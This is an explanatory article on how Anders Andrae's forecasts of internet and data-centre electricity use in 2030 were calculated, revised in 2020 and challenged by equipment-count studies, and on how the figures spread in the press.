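# Anders Andrae's 2020 revision of his forecast of internet electricity use in 2030

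## The 2015 forecast and how it was calculated

Information and communication technology (ICT) consists of users' devices, the networks that carry data, and data centres, which are buildings full of servers, storage drives and network equipment. Most of what people do online passes through a data centre. Anders Andrae, a specialist in life cycle assessment at the Swedish arm of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, has published several forecasts of how much electricity ICT will need. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), a widely quoted paper he wrote with his colleague Tomas Edler, sets out a best, an expected and a worst case for 2030. In the worst case, communication technology uses 51% of the world's electricity. In the expected case, data centres alone use 2,967 terawatt-hours. In 2020 Andrae published a revision as sole author, *New perspectives on internet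 electricity use in 2030*, which lowers the expected figure for data centres to 974 terawatt-hours, about a third as much.

Figures like these matter to grid planners because new lines and substations take years to build. *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine's review of 258 estimates from 46 publications, describes how unexpected demand from data centres in West London, equal to that of tens of thousands of homes, threatened to delay housing projects into the late 2020s. It also reports that electricity use by Irish data centres rose from 1.2 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 3.0 in 2020, and cites a projection that they will use 27% of the country's electricity by 2029. Forecasts that are too high also do damage, because they lead to spending on capacity that nobody uses.

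A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, and the world used around 20,000 TWh of electricity in 2010. An exabyte (EB), the unit for yearly data traffic, is a billion gigabytes. Electricity intensity is electricity use divided by traffic, and its value is the same in TWh per EB as in kilowatt-hours per gigabyte.

Researchers estimate the internet's electricity use in two main ways. A bottom-up estimate counts the installed equipment and multiplies it by the power each kind draws, with an allowance for cooling. It needs good data on sales and stocks of servers, and researchers seldom extend it more than a few years ahead because they would have to guess what future equipment will be like. An extrapolation takes a starting value, scales it by the growth of some indicator such as data traffic, and subtracts an assumed gain in efficiency. It can be extended any number of years ahead,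 but its weak point is the assumption that electricity use follows the indicator.

Andrae and Edler used extrapolation to forecast the electricity use of networks and data centres. They called the method "top-down", a term that Mytton and Ashtine reserve for estimates built on metered or national totals. They chose it because they judged the field too large to measure every type of equipment and did not know in detail how each device and its use would change. They recognised that the choice of method could affect the result, and pointed to a bottom-up study of video streaming in the United States, which had found that networks and consumer devices used most of the energy and data centres a negligible share.

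### Scope and results

The forecast covers the use of consumer devices, fixed networks, mobile networks and data centres, and also the electricity that goes into manufacturing all of them. Televisions and the boxes attached to them are in the count, and make up around 70% of the device total, so studies that leave them out arrive at smaller sums. Andrae and Edler obtained these figures for 2030:

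| TWh in 2030 | Best case | Expected case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices | 328 | 670 | 1,108 |
| Fixed networks, wired | 825 | 2,641 | 7,912 |
| Fixed networks, Wi-Fi | 153 | 889 | 4,529 |
| Mobile networks (rounded) | 34 | 200 | 2,800 |
| Data centres | 1,137 | 2,967 | 7,933 |
| Production | 221 | 903 | 6,467 |
| All communication technology | 2,698 | 8,265 | 30,715 |
| Share of world electricity | 8% | 21% | 51% |

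The forecast has data centres using between 3% and 13% of world electricity in 2030, up from about 1% in 2010. These percentages are shares of different world totals. Andrae and Edler assumed that all other electricity use would grow by 3% a year and added communication technology to it, for a world total of about 35,000 TWh in the best case and 61,000 TWh in the worst. For comparison, they cited an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection of about 28,000 TWh for the entire world in 2030, which communication technology alone exceeds in their worst case.

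The figures in the production row are the least reliable. For networks and data centres, Andrae and Edler estimated the electricity used to make equipment as a fixed share of its lifetime electricity, 15% in the worst case, rather than counting the equipment manufactured. Any overestimate of the electricity used in operation therefore also inflates the production figure. They acknowledged that the worst-case figure relied too heavily on this imprecise method.

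They expected the outcome to lie, "with a high likelihood", somewhere around an average of the best and expected cases, which for data centres is about 2,050 TWh. They called the worst case for data centres "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic", and added that economics would probably prevent it. People who quoted the 51% figure rarely included that remark.

### The data centre calculation

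The indicator for data centres is annual traffic, which covers all the data that moves within data centres, between them and out to users. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, had projected that traffic within and between data centres would grow by 23% a year up to 2018. Andrae and Edler extended that rate to 2030 and added the fixed and mobile traffic of all internet users. The total rises from 1,400 exabytes (EB) in 2010 to 80,000 EB in 2030 in the best case, 107,000 EB in the expected case and 156,000 EB in the worst.

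Users' traffic accounts for nearly all of the difference between the cases. Without it, about 50,000 EB remains in both the best case and the worst. The mobile part of the worst case is 58,000 EB, and Andrae and Edler tested whether this was plausible by imagining how people would watch video in 2030. They assumed 10.66 billion mobile devices, most of them playing high-resolution video for an hour and a half a day. This came to 51,400 EB, more than half of it three-dimensional 8K video on tablets. They concluded that mobile traffic could rise enormously, but the result depends heavily on their guess about tablets.

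The next input is data centres' electricity use per exabyte in 2010: 0.135 TWh in the best case, 0.14 in the expected case and 0.142 in the worst. The expected case gives a total of 1,400 × 0.14 = 196 TWh for data centres that year. This is close to the 194 TWh that Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, gave for 2010 from an equipment count. Koomey's figure for 2018 was only 205 TWh.

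From there the model moves forward a year at a time, multiplying the previous year's electricity by the growth in traffic and by an efficiency factor. A gain of 10% a year means a factor of 0.90. Over twenty years the intermediate traffic figures cancel out, which leaves

2030 use = 2030 traffic × 2010 intensity × the product of the yearly efficiency factors for 2011–2030.

In the expected case the gain is 10% a year for the eleven years from 2011 to 2021 and 5% a year for the nine years from 2022 to 2030:

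107,000 EB × 0.14 TWh/EB = 14,980 TWh

14,980 TWh × 0.90¹¹ × 0.95⁹ ≈ 2,963 TWh

The published figure is 2,967 TWh, so rounding probably explains the small gap. The same arithmetic gives about 1,139 TWh for the best case, with 15% a year until 2021, and about 7,941 TWh for the worst case, with 5% throughout. Both are within a few terawatt-hours of the published results.

Because the intermediate years cancel, the result does not depend on how traffic changes between 2010 and 2030. An error in the 2030 traffic figure, however, changes the electricity figure in the same proportion. If traffic in 2030 is half the forecast amount, electricity use is also half the forecast amount.

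Andrae and Edler took the intensity values from Corcoran and Andrae (2013), *Emerging Trends in Electricity Consumption for Consumer ICT*, which uses 0.135 and 0.14 TWh/EB as starting values for core networks, the long-distance lines that carry data. Corcoran and Andrae chose them after looking at the sustainability reports of two telecoms operators, Verizon and Telecom Italia, and described them as speculative. The same passage gives the improvement rates of 15%, 10% and 5% a year, also for networks.

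For data centres, Corcoran and Andrae had used a simpler method. They took an estimate of electricity use in 2010 by Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, extended it to 2012, and then assumed the same growth rates as for core networks. They called this "a relatively crude approach" but the best they had. The 2015 model has a separate traffic series for data centres, but it still assumes that electricity use grows in proportion to traffic, minus efficiency gains. That may be a fair first guess for a cable or a router. But a server uses most of its power for computing and storage, and it is much less obvious that this work grows in proportion to the data going in and out.

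### The slowdown after 2021

The efficiency gain falls to 5% a year in every scenario from 2022. Andrae and Edler expected it to become harder to save electricity through Moore's law, chipmakers' long-running tendency to double the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. For decades, shrinking transistors had reduced the electricity needed per calculation, but by 2015 many engineers thought these savings were ending.

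The reason was sensible, but the 5% figure had little support. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* cites two magazine articles at this point. A 2015 *PCWorld* article reports Intel's view that Moore's law would continue through the next generations of chips, and a 2012 *Time* article is about a physicist who thought the law was already collapsing. Neither is an obvious source for a rate of 5%, and Mytton and Ashtine noted that the paper does not explain why it uses that figure.

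The 2030 forecast for data centres depends heavily on the assumed efficiency gain after 2021. The following figures are calculated from the paper's own inputs, with only that rate changed. If the expected case keeps its 10% annual gain until 2030, data centres use about 1,821 TWh that year instead of 2,963 TWh. If the gain rises to 20% a year from 2022, they use about 631 TWh. Andrae's 2020 figure of 974 TWh lies between these two results. A 20% gain would have been high, but Andrae and Edler assumed 22% a year for mobile networks until 2021 in the same paper's expected case, and cited Telecom Italia's reported gains of more than 22% a year.

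The assumed slowdown in efficiency gains also raises the low end of the range without changing the high end. The worst case already has gains of 5% a year from the start, so the slowdown does not affect it. The best case changes most, because its annual gain drops from 15% to 5%; without the drop it would end at about 419 TWh instead of 1,139. The "best case" of 1,137 TWh therefore depends on efficiency gains falling by two thirds in 2022, and data centres might use less if that does not happen.

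Small differences in the yearly efficiency gain have a large effect by 2030 because they compound. Traffic in the expected case grows by an average of 24% a year. If the electricity used per unit of traffic falls by 5% a year, total consumption grows by about 18% a year. If it falls by 10%, consumption grows by about 12%, and a fall of 20% roughly cancels the growth in traffic. Andrae and Edler calculated that, even in the best case, holding data centres' consumption at its 2015 level until 2030 would require the electricity per exabyte to fall by a factor of 17, or about 17% a year. They expected it to fall by a factor of four.

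### How the figures spread

In October 2017 Andrae updated the forecast to say that ICT could reach 20% of world electricity by 2025, roughly the share that the expected case of 2015 had projected for 2030. Climate Home News' *‘Tsunami of data’ could consume one fifth of global electricity by 2025* brought the figure into the news that December. TechCentral.ie's *Data ‘tsunami’ to absorb 20% of world electricity* (2017) named John Vidal as the journalist. The phrase in the Climate Home News headline came from Andrae, who said, "We have a tsunami of data approaching."

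Unlike its headline, the Climate Home News article made clear that Andrae's 20% assumed no dramatic increase in efficiency. Near the end, it also gave his best case, in which power saving continues and demand for data grows more slowly. Confusingly, the article said that "industry power demand" would rise from 200–300 TWh a year to 1,200 or even 3,000 TWh by 2025. These must be figures for data centres, because the same article put ICT as a whole at 3–5% of world electricity in 2015, which is at least 600 TWh.

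A separate study in the article added to the confusion. Its researchers, based in the United States, were about to forecast that ICT could cause up to 3.5% of global emissions by 2020 and 14% by 2040. *The Guardian* also carried the report, and Decision Marketing's *Technology sector to use 20% of global power by 2025* described it as quoting American research and listed the 20% figure first among the findings. The World Economic Forum's *Why your smartphone is contributing to climate change* (2017) combined the two studies, saying that connected devices could produce 14% of emissions by 2040 and that "this would result in" the industry using about 20% of electricity by 2025. That sentence omits the condition about efficiency.

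Something similar had happened to the earlier forecasts. The Independent reported that the world's data centres had used 416.2 TWh of electricity "last year". Corcoran and Andrae had projected exactly that figure for 2015 in their expected case, so a projection seems to have been reported as a measurement. According to IEA figures reported by Scientific American, data centres reached 415 TWh in 2024. *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*, a notice from the International Institute of Refrigeration, repeats the 2015 paper's figure of 2,967 TWh. It adds that cooling makes up about half of data centre consumption and could therefore need almost 4% of the world's electricity by 2030. This estimate applies cooling's present-day share to the middle scenario of an extrapolation.

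Researchers also built on the model. Mytton and Ashtine traced the link between traffic and electricity from the 2013 report to the 2015 paper, and then to a 2019 report by The Shift Project, a French think tank. Many mainstream outlets then cited the 2019 report. Readers who saw the claim in several places could reasonably have thought that several groups had found the same thing.

The IEA objected early to what it called alarming headlines. Its commentary for energy policy makers, *Data centres and energy*, quotes the "tsunami" headline and contradicts it, citing the efficiency of very large data centres, but grants that such buildings can strain a small country's grid. McKenzie (2021) still wrote in *Powering the beast*, a January column in *Physics World*, that the internet would use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025, and argued that this was not a bad thing. Andrae had already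 published his lower forecast for data centres by then.

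## What equipment counts showed about data centre electricity

By 2020, researchers could check the growth that the 2015 forecast assumed for its first decade. Eric Masanet, an energy researcher then at Northwestern University, did so with Shehabi, Koomey and two other co-authors in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, published in *Science* that February. They objected to "oft-cited yet simplistic analyses" in which data centres had doubled their electricity use over the past decade and would triple or quadruple it in the next. Their own count is the source of Koomey's figures of 194 TWh for 2010 and 205 TWh for 2018, a rise of only 6%.

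### How an equipment count works

Masanet and Lei (2020) pointed out in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that nobody at the time compiled official statistics on data centre electricity worldwide, so any global figure had to come from a model. In a bottom-up model, researchers start with the number of servers, storage drives and network devices that manufacturers have shipped. They then assume how long owners keep these devices and estimate how many are running in a given year.

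The power draw is hardest to estimate for servers, because it depends on how busy they are. The wattage on a specification sheet is a poor guide: it adds up every component at full power at the same moment, which a working server hardly ever reaches. A later American count by several of the same researchers, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, uses a weighted average instead:

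average power = working power × share of time working + idle power × share of time idle

For an ordinary server, the working power is the highest it draws in practice, and its average utilisation is used as the share of time it spends working. A server that draws 400 watts at full load and 200 watts when idle, and runs at 30% of its capacity on average, would draw an average of 260 watts and use about 2,280 kilowatt-hours a year.

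The final step adds the electricity used for cooling and lighting and lost in the power supply. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the whole building's electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.5, the server in the example accounts for about 3,420 kilowatt-hours a year. The overhead varies greatly between an office server room and a "hyperscale" site, a very large data centre run by a cloud company, so researchers divide the equipment among types of data centre and calculate a PUE for each.

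### Why electricity use barely rose

Demand grew greatly between 2010 and 2018. Koomey gives a 26-fold rise in storage capacity and an 11-fold rise in data centre traffic. The number of compute instances, which are virtual machines running on physical servers, reached 6.5 times its 2010 level. Researchers use this number as a rough measure of computing output.

The number of physical servers rose by only 30%. The main reason was virtualisation, software that lets several applications share one machine, so that fewer machines stand idle. By 2018 each workload needed about a fifth as many servers as in 2010, and servers used about a quarter as much electricity per unit of computing. Electricity use per terabyte of storage fell by almost a factor of ten, but total capacity was 26 times as large, so the drives must still have used more than twice as much electricity in total.

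Average PUE fell by 25%, partly because most compute instances moved to large cloud sites with very efficient cooling. Together with a 6% rise in total use, this implies that the computing equipment's own consumption rose by about 40%. Savings on cooling and other overheads offset most of that increase, even though the fall in PUE was smaller than the other gains.

Those savings are hard to repeat, because an operator can eliminate the same waste only once. PUE cannot fall below 1, and Google's American data centres had reached 1.08 by 2023, according to Mytton in *How much energy do data centers use?*. Arman Shehabi, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, described the earlier waste in Data Center Dynamics' *Don't look to the past for tomorrow's data center efficiencies*. At a data centre in 2005, Shehabi saw hot air mixing with cold and desk fans blowing it around, and compared the place to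 a refrigerator without a door.

Together, these changes cut the energy used per compute instance by about 20% a year. In their expected case of 2015, Andrae and Edler had assumed an efficiency gain of 10% a year, measured per unit of traffic, and average traffic growth of 24% a year. Koomey's figures imply that electricity per unit of traffic fell by about 25% a year, while traffic grew by about 35% a year. Andrae and Edler underestimated the gain in efficiency, but they do not seem to have exaggerated demand in these years, even allowing for differences in how the two studies define traffic.

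### What the researchers expected next

Masanet and his co-authors claimed only that the efficiency gains then available could keep electricity demand roughly constant through the next doubling of computing demand after 2018, "if policy makers and industry keep pushing efficiency", as Koomey put it. They wanted stricter efficiency standards and financial incentives, more research into new computing and cooling technology, and better data.

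Compute instances had been doubling about every three years. At that pace the next doubling would have ended around 2021, so the claim did not extend to 2030. The model's projection, which assumes that current trends continue, ends in 2023, at 209.6 TWh.

In Tasoff's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*, Masanet expected the remaining efficiency potential to last "several more years" and warned of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade". Axios' *Study* (2020) also quotes Masanet as saying that further gains were "not a guarantee" as servers approached the limits of Moore's law. Andrae and Edler had assumed a slowdown in efficiency gains because of the same concern, but they had specified its date and rate.

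In the United States, the flat period had already ended when the *Science* paper came out. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that American data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and about 76 TWh in 2018. The number of servers began to grow again in 2017, and by then there were enough AI servers with graphics processors to affect the total. A 2016 report from the same laboratory had expected American use to rise by only 4% between 2014 and 2020, which shows that an equipment count can miss a change only a year away.

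### The case against traffic as a predictor

Koomey and Masanet turned their objections into a general argument in *Does not compute*, a 2021 commentary in the journal *Joule*. According to Koomey (2021), in *Our new article published today in Joule*, the commentary's central lesson is that energy use does not necessarily grow with data traffic, because it depends on how fast efficiency improves.

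Part of the reason is that network equipment draws much of its power whether or not data is passing through it. Mytton explains that the draw depends mostly on the number of ports and their speed. A network that uses 1 TWh a year to carry 10 EB has an electricity intensity of 0.1 TWh/EB. If traffic doubles and the existing equipment can handle it, the network still uses about 1 TWh, and the intensity falls to 0.05 TWh/EB. Multiplying the new traffic by the old intensity would have predicted 2 TWh. Mytton and Ashtine accept intensity figures for dividing a known total among users, but consider them unsuitable for predicting future totals.

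Traffic jumped when people began working from home during the Covid-19 lockdowns, but network operators such as Telefónica reported no corresponding jump in energy use. This is good evidence about a period of months, when operators could draw on spare capacity, but weaker evidence about a decade, because operators whose traffic stays high eventually install more equipment. According to Mytton's *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Koomey and Masanet themselves warned against inferring long-term effects from short-term changes. They also cautioned that projections more than a few years ahead are probably very inaccurate. Equipment and the place where the work is done both change quickly, so an intensity figure soon goes out of date.

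The arithmetic of the 2015 formula is sound, but nobody can reliably project electricity intensity over twenty years. Forecasts can be too low as well as too high, because a traffic-based forecast largely misses the electricity used by tasks that need a lot of computing but move little data. UC Santa Barbara quotes Masanet as saying, "We're not saying the energy use of the internet isn't a problem".

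### A rival count and the data behind both

Published estimates of data centre electricity use vary most for future years. Slides on the review by Mytton and Ashtine give ranges for global use of 189 to 273 TWh in 2010, 196 to 1,200 TWh in 2020 and 146 to 1,929 TWh in 2030, leaving out the few estimates above 2,000 TWh. Mytton and Ashtine traced the 258 estimates in their review to 676 sources. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed publications, and 38% were reports without peer review. Another 11% had broken web links, and 10% of the citations were too vague to trace. They advised readers to be "highly cautious", especially about extrapolations.

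Mytton and Ashtine's findings also raise doubts about equipment counts. Of the 46 publications, 43% cited International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm that sells figures on equipment shipments. They show that three much-cited papers each use IDC's data directly and rely on it again by citing one another. Agreement between such studies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. They also note that a benchmark database widely used for server power is biased towards efficient models, which could make estimates of electricity use too low.

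The strongest challenge to the 2020 count came from another equipment count, by Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute in Berlin. He estimated that data centres used about 400 TWh worldwide in 2020, against 196 TWh in the model of Masanet's group. Mytton considered these the only two credible global estimates. In *Data centers 2018*, Hintemann (2020) found that data centre electricity use in Germany rose 6% in a single year, as much as Masanet's group had found worldwide over eight years.

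A large part of the gap comes from the computers that "mine" cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, which Hintemann included and Masanet's group left out. In *Rechenzentren 2021*, Hintemann and Hinterholzer put worldwide use in 2021 at 350 to 500 TWh and attributed about a quarter of that, probably 80 to 120 TWh, to mining. If mining used a similar amount in 2020, it accounts for roughly half of the gap.

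The two groups also disagreed about how far companies had moved their work from old data centres to the cloud. Such a move saves electricity only if they switch off the old equipment. In Germany, Hintemann and Hinterholzer found that the capacity of traditional data centres had stayed constant, and that cloud sites accounted for almost all the growth. Only about 5% of companies planned to give up their own data centres. Germany may not be typical, since about half of the world's hyperscale sites were in the United States in 2021. That matters for their global figure too, because they reached it by adapting a model of German data centres to worldwide server sales.

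Server power is another possible cause. Hintemann and Hinterholzer report that the highest power draw of two-processor servers in benchmark tests rose almost two and a half times between 2007 and 2021. Earlier American counts used a constant 365 watts, and Mytton notes that the 2024 count raised this to 600 watts for 2023. That revision brings the American assumptions closer to Hintemann's.

Mytton suspected that the global count of 196 TWh was on the low side, citing a 2017 projection of 104 TWh for the European Union alone in 2020. Together with the 76 TWh that American data centres used in 2018, that would leave only about 16 TWh for China and everywhere else, so either the European projection was too high or the global count was too low.

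How accurate the 2015 forecast looks depends on which count it is compared with. For 2020, Andrae and Edler's model gives 345 TWh in the best case and 660 TWh in the expected case, both far above the lower count of 196 TWh. Compared with Hintemann's estimate of around 300 TWh, which excludes cryptocurrency mining, the best case looks reasonable, but the expected case is still about twice as high. Mytton gives the IEA's later range for 2022 as 240 to 340 TWh without cryptocurrency, which is closer to Hintemann's figure than to the nearly flat path that Masanet's group projected.

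Nobody can settle the matter without data that companies have not published. Masanet's group released its spreadsheet, so other researchers can change the assumptions and rerun the model, but they cannot check how many servers each company operates or how busy those servers are. When Mytton and Ashtine were writing, Google and Microsoft published company-wide electricity figures, while Amazon gave a single carbon figure covering its data centres, deliveries and warehouses. Masanet and Lei said better data was needed most for China, because capacity there was growing quickly.

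Even estimates for past years can change when market data is revised. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, slightly lowered the earlier American figures, partly because reported shipments of graphics processors for 2023 and 2024 had been revised down. Ireland's statistics office uses a more direct method. Since January 2022 it has published data centre consumption from electricity meters, so researchers can check their count-based estimates against a national total.

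## The 2020 paper: new figures, concessions and replies

In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030* (*Engineering and Applied Science Letters*, 2020), Andrae kept the target year of the first forecast and cut the figure for data centres by about two thirds. IEA 4E (2025), an international programme on energy-efficient equipment, compared the forecast with its own model and gives Andrae's expected case as 375 TWh in 2023 and 974 TWh in 2030. The best case is 200 TWh in 2023 and 366 TWh in 2030. Andrae offered only these two scenarios and did not update the 2015 worst case, which produced the 51% headline.

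| Data centres, TWh | 2020 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 forecast, best case | 345 | 1,137 | 12.7% |
| 2015 forecast, expected case | 660 | 2,967 | 16.2% |
| 2020 forecast, best case | 196 | 366 | 6.4% |
| 2020 forecast, expected case | 299 | 974 | 12.5% |

The 2020 paper's expected case for internet electricity use in 2030 is lower than the best case in the 2015 forecast.

Most of the cut in the expected case comes from a lower starting point. If Andrae had corrected only the 2020 value, from 660 to 299 TWh, and kept the old growth rate, the figure for 2030 would have been about 1,344 TWh. Slower growth removes another 370 TWh. The two new starting values are close to the rival equipment counts by Masanet's group and Hintemann once cryptocurrency mining is left out, though the match may be a coincidence.

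In the new expected case, data centres' electricity use grows by less than 7% a year to reach 412 TWh in 2025, then by almost 19% a year until 2030. Growth in the 2015 model also speeds up, after 2021, so in the revision the steep rise starts a few years later and from a much lower level.

### Where the new figures came from

The dates suggest that the revision was not an answer to Masanet's group. Andrae had already published the same values for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in a 2019 article for the *International Journal of Green Technology*, before the group's *Science* paper came out in February 2020. Other equipment counts may have influenced him. According to Mytton and Ashtine, the 2019 article's sources include a study by Malmodin and Lundén, two researchers at telecoms companies who used operators' own measurements.

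Andrae did not publish the inputs behind the 974 TWh figure in the 2019 article, so nobody can rework it as they can the 2,967 TWh figure from 2015. Mytton and Ashtine make a similar complaint about another of his 2019 papers, in which he changed the 2015 model's traffic and efficiency rates without explaining the changes.

Andrae did publish the inputs for several other runs, which show how sensitive the result is to them. With traffic growing by 25% a year and electricity per unit of traffic falling by 22% a year, data centres use 163 TWh in 2030. With the same traffic growth and a fall of 14% a year, they use 1,393 TWh, although that run also starts from a slightly higher value in 2010. Mytton and Ashtine's slides give a range of 146 to 1,929 TWh for 2030, and both figures come from papers that Andrae published in 2019. In the 2020 paper, Andrae acknowledged that outlooks vary with their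 starting values and with "perceptual estimations" of future traffic and efficiency.

In *Energy efficiency in ICT is cause for optimism*, an interview published by Huawei, Andrae said his first forecast was too high because chips had become more efficient sooner than expected. Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021) suggest in *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT* that the forecast may also have extended trends that had already ended, since some of the 2015 paper's data for networks and data centres dated from 2011.

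### From bits to operations

The most important concession in the 2020 paper is that data traffic "may not be the best proxy metric for estimating computing electricity". Andrae thought that operations, the individual steps of a calculation, were more promising, both for forecasting and for scaling up equipment counts. The new method would multiply the number of operations by the joules used per operation, whereas the old one multiplies the number of bits moved by the joules used per bit.

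The 2015 starting value of 0.14 TWh/EB equals about 63 microjoules per bit. It is the total electricity data centres use divided by the data they move, regardless of how much computing the servers do. A server streaming a stored film sends a great deal of data but computes very little, while one that spends a day on a weather simulation may send only a small file. Measured by traffic, the film accounts for nearly all the electricity demand, and switching from films to simulations would appear to reduce it.

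IEA 4E points out that AI servers, such as those running chatbots, output mostly text, which is very little data, but handle large amounts of data internally. It knew of no research on how to count this internal data, so it could not adjust Andrae's forecast for AI.

Andrae had already tried the alternative in his 2019 papers. According to Mytton and Ashtine, he multiplied an estimate of the energy a processor uses per instruction by an estimate of the instructions that all the world's processors carry out in a year. Nobody measures that total directly. Companies often treat performance data as a trade secret, according to Tasoff's report on Masanet and Koomey's work, so a forecaster may know even less about the number of instructions than about traffic.

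The energy per operation is also hard to predict. Mytton and Ashtine give the example of Apple's M1 Max chip, announced in 2021, which did four to six times as much work per watt as a comparable Intel chip in benchmark tests with many tasks running in parallel. IEA 4E warns that a chip's theoretical speed overstates the real gain in efficiency, because memory, software and network connections limit how fast the chip runs in practice.

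A forecast based on a unit other than traffic still compounds its assumed growth rate. IEA 4E's model uses computing capacity and efficiency instead of traffic, and its base case, which puts no limit on the supply of chips or power, reaches 2,510 TWh in 2030. When IEA 4E lowered the assumed growth of AI capacity from 283% to 150% a year and changed nothing else, the result fell to 400 TWh, a wider gap than the one between Andrae's two forecasts.

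### Andrae's objections to other studies

Andrae made five objections to "several existing" studies of ICT's power use. He did not name any study or researcher in the abstract that lists them, so they are not a direct reply to Masanet or Koomey. Only some of the objections apply to the work of Masanet's group.

Andrae thought other studies covered too small an area and too short a period. Many do cover a single country, and the global count by Masanet's group leaves out cryptocurrency mining and deliberately stops at 2023. Andrae's own boundaries also have gaps. Mytton and Ashtine note that the 2015 paper counts the networks inside data centres with the world's other networks instead of in the data centre figure. Freitag and colleagues found that all three main research groups they examined, including Andrae's, had missed part of the supply chain. Correcting for this raised ICT's share of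 greenhouse gas emissions in 2020 from 1.8–2.8% to 2.1–3.9%.

Later evidence better supports the charge that researchers overestimated future savings. Ifri (2025), a French institute for international relations, reports that efficiency gains began to level off and that data centres used 460 TWh in 2022, including cryptocurrencies. However, consumption may have risen because demand grew faster, not because efficiency stalled. Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. IEA 4E puts it at about 17% a year for hyperscale data centres, compared with 2% in a Goldman Sachs model. The higher figure comes from laboratory tests of only three server configurations, and IEA 4E wants it checked against working data centres. Masanet's group had said only that savings could absorb one more doubling of demand.

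Andrae also objected to using past consumption as a guide to the future. The objection is sound. Electricity use was flat because two large trends nearly cancelled out, and a modest change in either would end the plateau. When he tried the method himself in 2019, extending a historical growth rate of 4.4% a year gave only 318 TWh for 2030. He expected a break from the past because of "unprecedented data traffic growth". This argument is weaker, because the volume of traffic was unprecedented but its growth rate was not. In the Huawei interview, Andrae put the growth of global internet traffic since 2017 at about 26% a year, against about 35% for data centre traffic between 2010 and 2018. The two series measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of an acceleration.

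Few researchers on the other side, if any, seem to have believed that Moore's law would last "forever". Masanet had warned about its limits, and Freitag and colleagues report that Malmodin and Lundén accepted that it had slowed since 2012, but expected the slowdown to take time to affect equipment in use. Chips are physically hard to keep improving because smaller and faster transistors run hotter, which led manufacturers to limit processor speeds in 2004, and layers are now so thin that electrons jump across them. Freitag and colleagues count Andrae among the experts who thought that efficiency gains might be ending, but in the interview he said that some chips might already perform better than the predictions for 2030.

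The last objection was that other studies foresaw no problem with extra cooling. Ifri partly supports this objection, reporting that PUE "completely stalled". If PUE stops falling, each server needs no more cooling than before, but total consumption loses the savings that offset most of the growth in the computing equipment's own consumption up to 2018. The problem may be smaller for AI equipment, where IEA 4E expects cooling and other overheads to make up a smaller share of consumption.

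Andrae concluded that ICT would use more electricity in 2030 than in 2020, but that planned savings and innovation would probably keep its consumption "under some kind of control". Masanet, who also feared a sharp rise later in the decade, could have accepted most of this conclusion. They still disagreed about how fast efficiency could improve.

### Is a gain of 20% a year "hugely optimistic"?

One scenario in the 2020 paper assumes that the energy used per bit, in data centres and networks, improves by 20% every year until 2030. Andrae called this "hugely optimistic". Masanet's group had just found that the energy used per compute instance had fallen by about 20% a year since 2010. It looks as though one side was dismissing as fantasy what the other had already measured, but the two rates have different denominators:

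energy per bit = energy per compute instance ÷ bits moved per compute instance

Traffic grew faster than the number of compute instances between 2010 and 2018, so each instance moved about 1.7 times as much data in 2018 as in 2010, an increase of nearly 7% a year. Together with the 20% yearly fall in energy per instance, this accounts for the 25% yearly fall in energy per bit that Koomey's figures imply. Energy per bit, the unit Andrae uses, fell faster in data centres over those years than it does in his most optimistic scenario.

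Even if data centres had used 400 TWh in 2018, about twice as much as Masanet's group found, energy per bit would still have fallen by 19% a year, assuming the same 2010 value and the same traffic.

Andrae had reasons to doubt that energy use per bit could keep falling this fast. His scenario includes networks and runs for another ten years, after which each bit would need only about a ninth as much energy. Much of the earlier gain also came from savings that operators can make only once. It is fair to call the assumption optimistic, but "hugely" is hard to defend because the rate is close to that of the previous decade. Combined with the 26% traffic growth that Andrae later reported, it would make electricity use rise by less than 1% a year.

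The relation between the two rates can also reverse. Suppose new chips halve the energy needed for each computation, but each computation sends out only a tenth as much data. Energy per bit then becomes five times as high, although the hardware is twice as efficient. If computing moves in that direction, joules per bit could improve by well under 20% a year even if hardware efficiency keeps improving. Andrae's doubts about the rate would then be right, but for reasons that have little to do with Moore's law.

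### Later statements and the old figures

Freitag and colleagues asked Andrae about his first forecast while preparing their 2021 review. He told them that its best case was the more realistic one for 2020. He was referring to greenhouse gas emissions, of which ICT would produce about 1.5% in the best case and 6.3% in the worst. For data centres, even the best case is higher than the figure based on equipment counts. It puts their 2020 emissions at 217 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Freitag and colleagues calculate about 129 million tonnes from the 205 TWh that Masanet's group found for 2018.

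The Huawei interview is undated, but Andrae's references to 2017 and to "the last five years" suggest it took place around 2022. When asked about the claim that ICT could use 20% of the world's electricity by 2025, Andrae said the figure "looks way too high" and that ICT would probably stay at about 10%. He added that demand for servers had grown in ways he had not foreseen in 2017, and that new data centres would push consumption up.

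The trade publication Data Center Dynamics looked for the source of claims, quoted in 2021, that data centres and communications would use 8% or even 20% of world electricity by 2030. It traced them to Andrae, who agreed in a podcast that the figures were too high. This is hard to reconcile with the interview, because a share of 10% in 2025 would already exceed the 2015 paper's best case of 8%. He may have been counting different things on the two occasions, since including televisions and manufacturing changes the total considerably.

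In the podcast Andrae also discussed the "handprint" of ICT, the emissions that people avoid by using digital services in place of physical ones, and argued that the internet saves far more emissions than it causes. In the interview, however, he granted that most case studies of such savings were rather simple and that rebound effects, where cheaper services lead people to use more of them, were hard to measure. Freitag and colleagues found little evidence of the large savings the industry had predicted.

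People kept citing the old numbers after the revision, including in McKenzie's column, and Data Center Dynamics remarked that they still often appeared out of context. This may be partly because the 2020 paper offered no equally simple replacement. Its abstract gives no total for 2030 and no share of world electricity, and its only percentage is the 20% annual improvement in joules per bit.

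## The forecasts against AI-driven demand, 2022 to 2026

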